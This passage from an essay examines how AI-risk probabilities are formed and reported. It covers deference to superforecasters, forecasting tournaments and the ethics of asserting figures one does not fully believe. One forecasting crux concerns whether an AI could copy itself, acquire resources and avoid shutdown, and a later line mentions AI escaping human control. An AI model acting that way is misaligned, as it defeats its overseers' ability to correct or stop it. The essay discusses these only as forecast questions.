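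The two estimates Robins pools are also for different outcomes. The superforecasters estimated the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity. Robins notes that this is a weaker condition than extinction, which suggests that their estimate for extinction would be lower still. But his definition of doom also includes outcomes other than extinction. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would count only towards his 42%, and a disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would count only towards their 0.88%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, commenting under the 2025 post, put his own probability of doom at 20 to 30% but of literal extinction at less than 5%. In most of what he counts as doom, people survive without control over their future. If some superforecasters think likewise, part of the gap that Robins closes by deferring to them comes from different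 definitions rather than disagreement.

Choosing whom to defer to makes as much difference as choosing the weight. In the 2026 survey, AI experts and the general public both gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, but his formula gives neither group any weight. If he had divided the 60% weight equally between the superforecasters and Samotsvety's 32%, he would have reported about 27%. The 0.12% he relied on in 2025 also depended on who was selected. Jeroen Willems, another commenter, observed that the study had deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical about AI risk, so it couldn't show what superforecasters in general believed.

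### Two kinds of adjustment

Robins has used "adjustment" for two different things. One was deferring to superforecasters, where he moved towards an estimate because good forecasters held it. The other was lowering his estimate because past prophecies had failed, which corrected for something his list of claims had left out. This second correction didn't depend on anyone else's estimate of AI risk, so by Aird's definition it belongs in the independent impression.

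On this definition, his independent impression in 2025 was about 28%, which is three quarters of 37.5%. It then rose to 42% in 2026, a bigger change than his own account suggests. Some of his apparent loss of trust in other people was a change of mind about history. The factor for insiders is harder to classify. He guessed at their beliefs from their behaviour and trusted those beliefs because insiders might have secret information, which is an indirect form of deference.

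The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly corrects for what its models leave out. It forecasts dates rather than the risk of catastrophe. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would match the best engineer at a leading AI company on any coding task, while working much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's two models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. According to its label, the adjusted figure allows for factors outside the models, which might include wars or recessions.

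In AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was late 2030 according to the model and mid-2032 after adjustment. He moved the date back mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because it didn't represent the possibility that developers would run short of data. But his adjustment made his forecast of what happens next more alarming. The model gave a 43% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in under three years, and he raised it to 60% because the model left out automation in the rest of the economy, including chipmaking.

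Kokotajlo kept the model's median date but gave more probability to both very early and very late dates. The group has since revised its numbers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes events as moving at about 70 to 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted.

None of these corrections comes from deferring to other people. The group considered relying on experts but decided that the experts disagreed too much and that most hadn't thought deeply about the question. So although both estimates are labeled "all-things-considered", by Aird's definition Lifland's mid-2032 is close to an independent impression, while Robins's 17.42% is mostly an average with other people's estimates.

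One practical advantage of adjusting for a model's gaps is that someone can later check whether the gaps were there. Lifland had pushed his first forecast later because he suspected the model had unknown errors. The group then found a bug that had made the median about nine months too early, and when it rebuilt the model, the date moved several years later. It is much harder to check whether superforecasters deserved 60% of the weight or 80%, at least before 2050. But readers can't check every correction for a gap. Kokotajlo mentions private information that inclined him towards somewhat earlier dates, and readers have to take his word for how much.

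### What 17.42% means on its own

As with Hinton's 10 to 20%, a reader who sees only the title of the 2026 post cannot work out Robins's own estimate of AI risk. Someone whose reasoning led to about 84%, and who gave superforecasters 80% of the weight, would have reported the same 17.42%.

Comparing the two titles is worse, because a reader who knew only that a careful writer had gone from 3.38% to 17.42% would suppose that AI had become five times as dangerous. The decimals also make the figures look like measurements, though Robins told Shapira in 2025 that his 95% error bars ran from about one in a thousand to 80 or 90%.

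Anyone who combines Robins's 17.42% with the superforecasters' 0.88% will also count the superforecasters twice, because his figure already includes theirs. A plain average of the two is about 9.1%, and it gives the superforecasters 80% of the weight, with 50% coming directly and 30% through Robins's figure.

In 2025, Jason suggested that the post open with both numbers, because few people would read for 24 minutes to learn how much the adjustments changed the estimate. The 2026 post does open that way. Given both numbers and the weight, a reader who trusts superforecasters more than Robins does can redo the calculation in a few seconds.

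### Whether the answer came first

Before doing any calculation in 2025, Robins thought the risk was between 1% and 5%. His first result, 2.76%, was near the middle of that range. He warned readers to be suspicious when someone argues at length for what they already believed, and promised that he had not set out to confirm his guess.

Shapira asked Robins to forget the arithmetic and consult his intuition, and Robins said 3%. Robins raised the possibility of motivated reasoning himself, then suggested instead that his intuition was 3% because he had been taking the superforecasters and the rest into account all along. This may be true. A gut feeling can contain sound evidence that a chain of nine guesses leaves out, and Shapira agreed that multiplying the claims gives only a rough approximation. But if the intuition and the calculation are based on the same information, their agreement isn't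 evidence that either is right.

In the 2026 post, Robins admits that the inside view had "seemed far too high for me", so he reduced it. A year earlier, Jason had suggested that Robins might have chosen larger or smaller factors if his own analysis had produced a different estimate. If so, a higher inside view would have led him to choose factors that reduced it more, and the headline estimate would have stayed at about 3% whatever he concluded about AI.

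Nothing suggests that Robins believed a higher number and strategically reported a lower one. He published every step, changed his mind in public, and eventually reported a figure far outside his original range. He seems to have believed 3%. But a sincere person can still drift toward the answer that feels reasonable, particularly when no rule fixes the weights. All three of his 2025 factors lowered the estimate. Shapira proposed one that would raise it, based on the mass extinctions in Earth's history. Robins rightly pointed out that it wasn't very convincing, but he hadn't offered any upward factor of his own. Lifland's corrections went in both directions, as you would expect from someone looking for errors rather than for a lower number.

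The same freedom could have helped raise the estimate in 2026, after a year of alarming news. Robins had a reason to trust superforecasters less, but no particular reason to stop at 60%.

One way to guard against this is to set the weights before working out the inside view, and to change them only for reasons that would apply whether the estimate rose or fell. If Robins had used linear pooling with an 80% weight on superforecasters in both years, he would have reported 7.6% in 2025 and 9.1% in 2026. With a 60% weight, the figures would have been 15.1% and 17.4%. In either case, his estimate would have risen by between 15 and 20%, much closer to how far his own view of AI had moved.

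## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what forecasters did after seeing each other's numbers

Robins decided on his own how far to move towards forecasters he had never met. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose figures he used, had earlier given 169 people the same choice while letting them argue with those who disagreed. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, who had earned the title by accurately forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity.

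Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts privately, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the institute merged the teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they gave written explanations for them.

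Paying forecasters for accuracy is hard when a question resolves in 2100, and impossible if the outcome is extinction. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and they scored well if those predictions were close. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommends measures of this kind for questions that nobody can score in the ordinary way. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Participants could therefore earn money by understanding and persuading the other side, but not by agreeing with it.

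Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the final median estimates for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
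| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert figures come from only about 30 people, the AI specialists among the 80.

### How far they moved

For extinction by 2100, Karger also gives the medians from the private first stage, which were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by less than a fifth in log-odds. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

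If each group had given the other's median the same weight as its own, both would have arrived at 3.25%. The experts moved slightly past that point, while the superforecasters moved away from it. From the medians alone, the experts might appear to have taken Lewis's advice about peers and the superforecasters to have ignored it.

The experts' median estimate may have fallen for other reasons. Karger thought news during the tournament might have reassured them, because AI safety was getting more attention. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger didn't want to put much weight on the change, and the institute concluded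 that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active.

The superforecasters apparently gave the experts' opinion very little weight, or none, in their 0.38% forecast, even though they made it after months of discussion. The figure is closer to a group's independent impression than to an all-things-considered credence.

### Why they didn't move further

Each group had a familiar reason not to treat the other as peers. The experts could object that superforecasters have proved themselves only on short-term questions. The superforecasters could object that many experts chose their field because they were already worried. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If both groups were right to be suspicious, neither was obliged to change its forecasts, and the tournament left the dispute over who counts as a peer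 unresolved.

Some participants seem to have rejected deference altogether. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives personal estimates of existential risks. A superforecaster would answer that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs", and that an opinion someone is deferring to isn't evidence. These exchanges were unproductive, but participants did sometimes update when someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. People trying to report independent impressions should behave this way. The prizes for useful explanations may have encouraged it, because "an expert I trust says 10%" is a poor explanation even when it is a good reason for a forecast.

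In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think the lack of movement in the forecasts would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. They observe that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

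The overestimate suggests a bias, since a worried person who thinks everyone else is worried too will see little reason to adjust their forecast. The difference between short and long forecasts is weaker evidence of bias. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would sincerely make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger said in the interview that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start.

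The discussions themselves may also have been poor. One participant commented under the institute's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question, and that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the disagreements. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

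### The sceptics and the concerned

The institute had by then run a second study that allowed far more time for AI. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI, a study they described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

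The forecasters estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Robins relied on the 0.12% figure in 2025. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

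Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because someone who thinks safety needs many successes starts from a different default than someone who thinks disaster needs many failures. But it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between the groups' estimates.

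Participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave a positive finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Both sides would take such a finding seriously, but they disagreed about how likely it was.

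The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes, including a collapse in population or wellbeing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. A sceptic who tells a journalist "0.12%" is being honest about this century, but readers will misunderstand the sceptic's view if the journalist prints it as the chance that AI ever goes badly wrong.

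The two groups' different dates reflected different background assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. In the larger tournament, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that such outlooks extend beyond AI. Seeing a colleague's number does little to change assumptions like these.

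Participants were willing to defer to some people, though. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign that people whose reasoning they trusted had learned something important. Distrust of the other group explains this better than a general refusal to defer, and the split between the groups resembles the two camps that Elga's view allows to persist.

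One commenter on the institute's summary thought the concerned group should have moved further. He argued that when a long argument fails to persuade clever people chosen for their forecasting record, it is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The sceptics also had some reason to move, since their own arguments had failed to persuade well-informed people, but they raised their median by only 0.02 percentage points.

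### Whose record was better

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, their worst miss among the AI results the report lists, and experts had given it only 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

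The experts' advantage disappears when the other topics are included. For example, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Overall, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who did well on these questions were as worried about existential risk as people who did badly. The results are therefore little help in choosing between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

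On questions with known answers, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, so most participants could have expected to improve their scores by adopting the group's number. This is Lewis's argument about thermometers applied to forecasters, and it is a good reason to think the participants deferred too little. Extinction by 2100 may be different, since a whole group can share a mistake that no early result exposes.

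Hadshar also reports that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to see less risk, which seems to favour low estimates. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were good at predicting one another, and they were no better than experts at predicting what experts would say. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may just know one another's views well.

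### The 2026 estimates

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 produced the superforecasters' medians that Robins used: 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Both are slightly higher than the tournament's 0.73% and 2.13%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate expert estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Separate estimates distinguish disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous that progress would be, which a single P(doom) combines. Two people who say 3% and 8% might agree about the danger of rapid progress and differ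 only over how likely it is.

The same survey included a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance and experts 62%. So superforecasters think harm on this scale is likely, but doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Which number a survey collects

Few surveys specify whether respondents should give their personal estimate or one adjusted for disagreement, though readers usually treat the published median as what respondents believe. AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's surveys of machine learning researchers, used three wordings to ask for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. None specified whether to allow for other people's opinions, although Grace had used the distinction in her own posts years earlier. The institute's account of its 2026 questions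 mentions no such instruction either.

Adjusting for disagreement affects the mean and the median differently. Suppose the answers to Grace's first wording, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, were all independent impressions. If every respondent had moved halfway to the median before answering, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop to 10.6%. If they had all moved halfway to the mean, the mean would still be 16.2%, but the median would rise to 10.6%. Readers can't tell from the published results how many respondents made either adjustment.

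Some surveys instead ask forecasters to predict other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question about how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This question is easier to settle, but someone with an unusual definition of general intelligence could give 20% while being sure that it will exist. The institute also asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. Its account of the panel's early results, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), first presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress itself. The institute changed the wording after readers objected.

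Someone on LessWrong asked people whether they give their inside view or their betting odds when they state a P(doom), and what their numbers are for each. Rohin Shah answered that he gives his independent impression, though his all-things-considered belief is pretty similar. Another reader said his answer depended on who was asking and why. Much of the time, he wrote, he gives a "signaling answer" that matches neither his real estimate nor any bet he could place. He said he does this partly to impress people or win them over, but also to start interesting conversations and find out how others think.

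An interviewer who averaged these two people's answers would be mixing a sincere estimate with a number chosen for its effect on the listener. People have less reason to choose numbers for effect in anonymous surveys, because nobody will know who gave them. Respondents can still differ over whether to give a personal estimate or one adjusted for disagreement, but adding a sentence to the question that specifies which is wanted would fix much of that.

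Asking people whether they have deferred wouldn't fix everything, because some people may have no settled number to report. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, their median estimate was about a million times lower if they answered in odds, with examples of very unlikely events, than if they answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested them. Where a change of format can move an estimate that far, that problem needs solving before the question of deference.

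### Asking twice

Some methods of consulting experts collect estimates before and after discussion. In the Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed during the Cold War, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and asks again, sometimes for several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague and to change their minds without embarrassment.

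The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a conversation. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss why they differ, and privately give a second set. The organiser averages the second-round estimates, so nobody has to agree to a joint figure. The tournament followed roughly the same order, but had more stages and offered prizes.

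The first-round estimates show how much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another. They are also better for combining with estimates from elsewhere, because one person's opinion is less likely to be counted twice. An official who has to decide now should usually prefer the second-round estimates, because by then people have corrected misreadings and heard facts they had missed.

But the second estimate may not be an all-things-considered credence. If the researcher who starts at 40% joins such a panel and finishes at 30%, she may have moved because of her colleagues' arguments, their lower numbers, or both. An organiser could find out which by asking her for an estimate after she sees the arguments without the numbers, and again after she sees the numbers.

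The tournament's participants saw numbers and arguments together, so nobody can tell from the results how much each changed their forecasts. For extinction by 2100, the average of the experts' and superforecasters' private medians is 3.25%, and the average of their final medians is 1.69%. If the experts lowered their estimates because they heard better arguments, 1.69% is the better informed single figure. If they did so out of deference, 1.69% counts the superforecasters' opinion twice, and 3.25% is the fairer average.

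## Philosophers who defend views they do not fully believe: what sincerity requires

Philosophers have argued for more than a decade about whether they can honestly defend views that disagreement has made them doubt. A philosopher who is modest in Christensen's sense should be unsure of nearly every contested view she holds. Yet philosophers usually write that a thesis is true instead of giving it a probability such as 40%.

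Zach Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), presents this as a dilemma. If disagreement matters as much as Lewis thinks, philosophers are irrational to believe their controversial views. But if they don't believe them, they seem no more sincere than students in a debating competition who argue for an assigned side. Barnett accepts the first claim for the sake of argument and argues against the second.

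### Inclinations

Suppose you work through a maths problem and get 3, but the answer at the back of the book is 4. You check your work twice and still get 3. You will probably conclude that the answer is 4 and that you have made a mistake you can't find, yet 3 still seems right every time you go through the steps. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a later paper that develops the same idea, uses this example to distinguish belief from inclination. Your inclination is what you judge to be true when you set aside the evidence from other people's opinions, so it is very close to Aird's independent impression.

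Barnett thinks a philosopher's views should be her inclinations. In his main example, Pat and most of her colleagues are convinced by the arguments for physicalism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. Opinion then shifts towards dualism, which denies this. Pat studies the new arguments and finds them weak. Because she respects her colleagues, her credence in physicalism may fall below 50%, in which case she should bet on dualism if she had to bet. But it would be strange for her to become a dualist because of how many colleagues accept dualism, while the arguments still seem to her to favour physicalism. Barnett considers her a sincere physicalist throughout.

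Barnett also argues that groups can do better when their members go by their inclinations. Imagine a team of five voting on a logic problem with two possible answers. Vi is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If everybody copies Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If everybody votes for their own answer, the team succeeds when Vi and at least two others are right, or when Vi is wrong and at least three others are right:

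$$0.9 \times 0.949 + 0.1 \times 0.738 \approx 0.928$$

So a player who has seen Vi's answer might vote for one that she herself thinks is probably wrong. But the case for doing this is weaker than it looks. If only one player copies Vi, the team is still right 92.8% of the time. If two copy her, her answer always gets three of the five votes, and the team's accuracy falls back to 90%. With these numbers, then, a player helps the team by sticking to her own answer only if exactly one teammate is copying Vi. If Vi were right only 85% of the time, it would help even if nobody else was copying her.

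The logic team example shows that acting on an inclination can be useful, but it doesn't show that stating one is sincere, because a vote isn't a statement of belief. An anonymous referee raised this objection with Barnett. Suppose a judge tells a juror to ignore a video of the defendant committing the crime because the police obtained it without a warrant. On the remaining evidence, the juror would conclude that he is innocent. Nobody would call that her sincere view, although she reached it the same way Pat reached hers, by setting some of the evidence aside.

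Barnett replies that the video is evidence about the crime, while the disagreement is evidence about how reliable Pat's thinking is. Even after learning that her thinking may be unreliable, Pat still has something to say for physicalism and still can't see anything wrong with it. This seems right, because the juror knows exactly what is wrong with the conclusion that the defendant is innocent, whereas Pat knows only that there is probably a flaw somewhere. But Barnett admits that Pat's commitment is not fully sincere in one respect, since she thinks dualism is more likely. Someone who hears only that she is a physicalist won't know she thinks this.

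He thinks philosophers should usually correct for biases they know they have, such as overrating elegant theories, before deciding what their views are. They would still disagree after doing this, so the field would still have people exploring different ideas, whereas if everyone deferred to everyone else, they would all end up undecided. By the same reasoning, a researcher who knows that she finds disaster stories too gripping should allow for this in the figure she presents as her own.

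### What listeners may expect

In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Sanford Goldberg argues that a speaker is sincere if she has the attitude that her words entitle her listeners to expect. If you need directions and someone tells you that the Empire State Building is at 34th Street and Fifth Avenue, you expect them to know. When a philosopher defends a disputed theory at a seminar, her listeners know that the question is hard and that people have long disagreed about it, so they expect her to regard the theory as defensible and to answer objections. She is insincere only if she doesn't regard it as defensible or isn't committed to defending it.

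Goldberg tentatively adds that a philosopher who defends a theory should think it more likely than not, though not likely enough to believe. Barnett objects that this requirement fails when there are more than two options. If three theories of ethics are equally popular, a modest philosopher should put roughly a third of her credence in each, so by this standard she could never hold any of them. Goldberg concedes in a footnote that someone might reasonably defend a theory that is unlikely to be true. His account of sincerity survives Barnett's objection because it requires only that the speaker have the attitude listeners expect, which could be weaker than the one he suggests.

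Philosophers' listeners may expect more than he supposes. He admits that many philosophers will insist they simply believe their theories. Alexandra Plakias, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, thinks that most authors believe what they publish and that readers assume so, but she treats this as a prediction about authors, not an obligation to readers. The distinction is fair, but a speaker who knows her listeners will wrongly assume she believes her claims can't rely on it for long without misleading them.

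Will Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, agrees with Goldberg about the importance of expectations but describes a different attitude. To endorse a theory is to commit to defending it and to building one's research on it, with the aim of helping inquiry succeed. A person can endorse a theory that she thinks is probably false. She might do so because it is easy to test, because nobody else is working on it, or because she invented it and will work harder on it than on anyone else's. None of these is a good reason to believe the theory, and the lack of other researchers working on it is a reason to doubt it. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren risked their professional standing by pursuing the correct theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when the consensus was against it.

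The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson finds endorsement spineless, as when someone tells a conference that a theory of knowledge is correct and then admits over drinks that he is only about 40% confident in it. Fleisher answers that endorsement can take more courage than belief, because an endorser can keep working on a theory while admitting that it is unlikely, whereas a believer who meets strong contrary evidence must give up the belief or become irrational.

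The speaker in the bar is being candid, and his colleagues probably understood the talk anyway, but someone who heard only the talk could be misled. Fleisher discusses this problem as "context collapse", in which a statement reaches people it wasn't meant for. He thinks the benefits of vigorous debate outweigh the occasional confusion, and that philosophers should do more to explain how their internal debates differ from public statements. That is reasonable for theories of knowledge, where a misunderstanding does little harm, but much less reassuring for a probability of human extinction, which a newspaper may print.

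Fleisher's distinctions suggest that endorsement doesn't extend to P(doom) figures. He separates advocacy, in which a speaker answers a disputed question and expects an argument, from evidential assertions, such as reports of experimental results, which listeners are meant to take on trust. Evidential assertions typically require belief. A researcher can argue at a workshop that AI will escape human control without fully believing it, just as a philosopher can argue for physicalism. But if she adds that the probability is 50%, many listeners will take the figure as evidence of what an informed person thinks, and some will average it with other people's estimates. If she picked 50% because nobody else was defending so high a number, their average will include a figure that was never an estimate.

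Endorsement doesn't excuse softening an estimate to keep one's influence with officials, because the reasons that justify endorsement must concern the success of inquiry. Fleisher also takes sincerity to mean intending not to deceive people or misrepresent oneself, and he applies this to more than assertions. If you tell a guest to go home while wanting them to stay, you are insincere even though you haven't stated anything false. A researcher is also insincere if she says 10% so that people will think she is more moderate than she is, even if 10% turns out to be a good estimate.

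### Publishing without belief

In *Publishing without belief* (2019), Plakias argued that philosophers do nothing wrong by publishing work they don't believe. In one of her examples, an author finds a good reply to some objections to a theory of ethics and publishes it as a defence of the theory, although he finds the theory implausible for other reasons. She thinks a rule against this would favour the arrogant, because people who take disagreement seriously believe fewer controversial claims and would have less to publish. Helen Beebee reaches a similar conclusion in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*. She argues that a professional philosopher's main job is to help produce works of philosophy, and that an author's state of mind doesn't affect how well she does that job.

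Wesley Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends the opposite rule, that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. He accepts that the rule has costs but thinks it benefits research overall. He argues in part that people form beliefs in response to evidence, so an author's belief in a claim is at least some evidence that it is true. Plakias points out that evidence is not the only influence on belief. People who have to argue for a position tend to become convinced of it and get worse at seeing its flaws, so an author may believe her paper's claims because she argued for them.

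Işık Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don’t Believe*, makes a more damaging objection. An author who doubts her own claim because of a weakness in her evidence, and doesn't say so, is hiding that weakness from her readers. Suppose a philosopher who opposes torture finds a mistake in one popular argument against using it in interrogations. She leaves out the better arguments against it, because they would make her article longer and harder to publish, and calls the article "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture". Readers would be right to feel cheated. But Sarıhan doesn't object to authors whose only doubt comes from persistent disagreement among philosophers. Readers learn nothing about a particular thesis from a doubt that applies to every controversial one, so a footnote would be enough, and even that is optional.

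Plakias replies to such critics that authors should present their evidence directly, which is why journals review papers without the author's name. Readers can criticise an author for hiding things or not doing the reading, whatever she believes. Plakias and Sarıhan disagree less than they seem to, since both can condemn the torture article for what it leaves out.

Sarıhan's distinction gives a sensible rule for technical papers on AI risk. A researcher who argues that a training method is dangerous needn't mention that many of her colleagues are less worried. But if one of them has told her about an experiment that seems to show the method is safe, she should mention the experiment.

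But this defence of publishing without belief assumes that readers can judge a paper's arguments without considering whether its author believes them. A radio listener who hears only "50%" has no arguments to judge. The figure is informative only because a well-informed person believes it, so if she doesn't, the listener has learned nothing about the risk.

Dang and Bright (2021) argued that even scientists' conclusions need not be accurate, justified or believed by their authors. *Scientific Method and Scientific Madness*, a summary of their argument, describes one of their examples, a hypothesis by the physicist William Bragg. The hypothesis was wrong, but it provoked critical research that led to advances in X-ray crystallography, and Bragg broke no norm of communication between scientists by presenting it. Scientists divide up the work and correct one another's errors, so a community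 can benefit from a bold conclusion that nobody should yet believe.

The worry is that conclusions reach people who can't correct them. Dang and Bright can reply that their claim covers only what scientists present to their peers. This protects their argument, but leaves it of little help to a researcher whose figures journalists will quote. Their claim also covers only conclusions, not data. Plakias and Fleisher disagree about much else, but both condemn an author who misrepresents the evidence.

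### Three sentences about one risk

Philosophers of language have proposed several rules for when a person may assert something. The knowledge norm, perhaps the most popular, requires you to know what you assert. A weaker norm requires only that you believe it. A third, the rational credibility norm, requires you to have good reason to believe it.

Suppose a researcher's own analysis puts the risk at 50%, but she believes it is 15% after allowing for people who disagree. (Hinton was in roughly this position in 2024, if he was deferring to others.) The table shows which norms she would satisfy by saying each of three sentences, and by saying the last one without its explanation.

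| | Does she know it? | Does she believe it? | Does she have good reason to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is 50%" | No | No | No |
| "My own analysis gives 50%" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I believe the risk is 15%, allowing for those who disagree" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The risk is 15%" | No | Yes | Only if she chose her peers and weights well |

The first sentence breaks all three norms, because by her own account the disagreement is evidence that 50% is too high. Another researcher might say the same sentence and satisfy the belief norm, if she thinks disagreement shouldn't change her estimate and her credence really is 50%. She still wouldn't know that the risk is 50%, but nobody knows that it is 15% or 0.1% either.

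Barnett suggests a rule for philosophy that would permit the first sentence. Under this rule, an assertion would be proper if it rested on a rational inclination, even one the speaker doesn't believe. At a workshop where everyone follows the rule, "the risk is 50%" would invite argument without deceiving anyone. In a newspaper, the same sentence would overstate what she believes by 35 percentage points. If her own analysis had given a lower figure than her colleagues', reporting that figure would understate what she believes.

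A researcher whose analysis gives 50% can truthfully say "My own analysis gives 50%" whatever she believes the risk to be. She can confirm the statement by looking at her analysis, and it doesn't commit her to thinking that the evidence supports 50%. Similarly, in the maths example, you get 3 but believe that the correct answer is 4. Most listeners won't draw this distinction. If an engineer tells you that by her calculation a bridge will hold, you will drive across it. If she privately expects it to collapse because every other engineer does, she has deceived you even though her statement was true. A researcher who gives the public the result of her own analysis should therefore add what she believes, unless it is clear that she has been asked only for that analysis.

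The third sentence is about her beliefs, so it is a lie if she still thinks the risk is 50% and says 15% to sound reasonable. Other researchers can tell from the explanation at the end that her figure already includes some of their opinions, but not how much those opinions changed it, because someone who started at 16% could give the same explanation. The explanation also doesn't show that 15% is a good estimate, since she can know that she believes something without having good reason to believe it.

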